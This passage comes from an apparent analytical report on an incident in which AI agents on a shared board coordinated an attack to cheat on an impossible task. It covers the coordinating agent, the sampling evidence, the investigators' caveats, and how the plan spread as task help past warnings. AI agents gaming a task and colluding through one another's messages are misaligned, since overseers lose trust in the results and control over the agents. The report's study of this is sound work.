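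It is harder to explain the choice of target this way. The evidence that messages spread the plan is considerable:

- By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack, and roughly 60% of its messages and files concerned it.
- The attack grew out of joint projects that had already formed on the board.
- One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with it, directly or through others.

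Nine out of 30 is a small sample, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The count includes assignments for all the joint projects, so it shows that agents passed work to each other but not how many joined the attack because of an assignment. It may also undercount recruits, since it misses anyone recruited by a different agent or persuaded just by reading the board.

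Most plausibly, the shared models and tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the messages turned hundreds of separate attempts into one course of action. We can't assume the remaining 500 or so agents on the board refused to join the attack, because some may have finished their runs before it began. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never took part in the board. Comparing agents that found the board with agents that didn't, all with the same model and the same impossible task, would show how often an agent picked this target by itself.

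Wijk and colleagues caution that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that their data missed a small part of the communication. Such errors could change the percentages but are unlikely to change the overall picture of agents working together.

In the chain experiments, having a task protected agents from the planted idea, because it was unrelated to their work and they forgot it. In July, the plan was presented as a way to help the agents with the task they were stuck on. Agents could therefore take it up without being asked to copy a text or adopt a cause, and a warning against self-spreading ideas might not have covered it.
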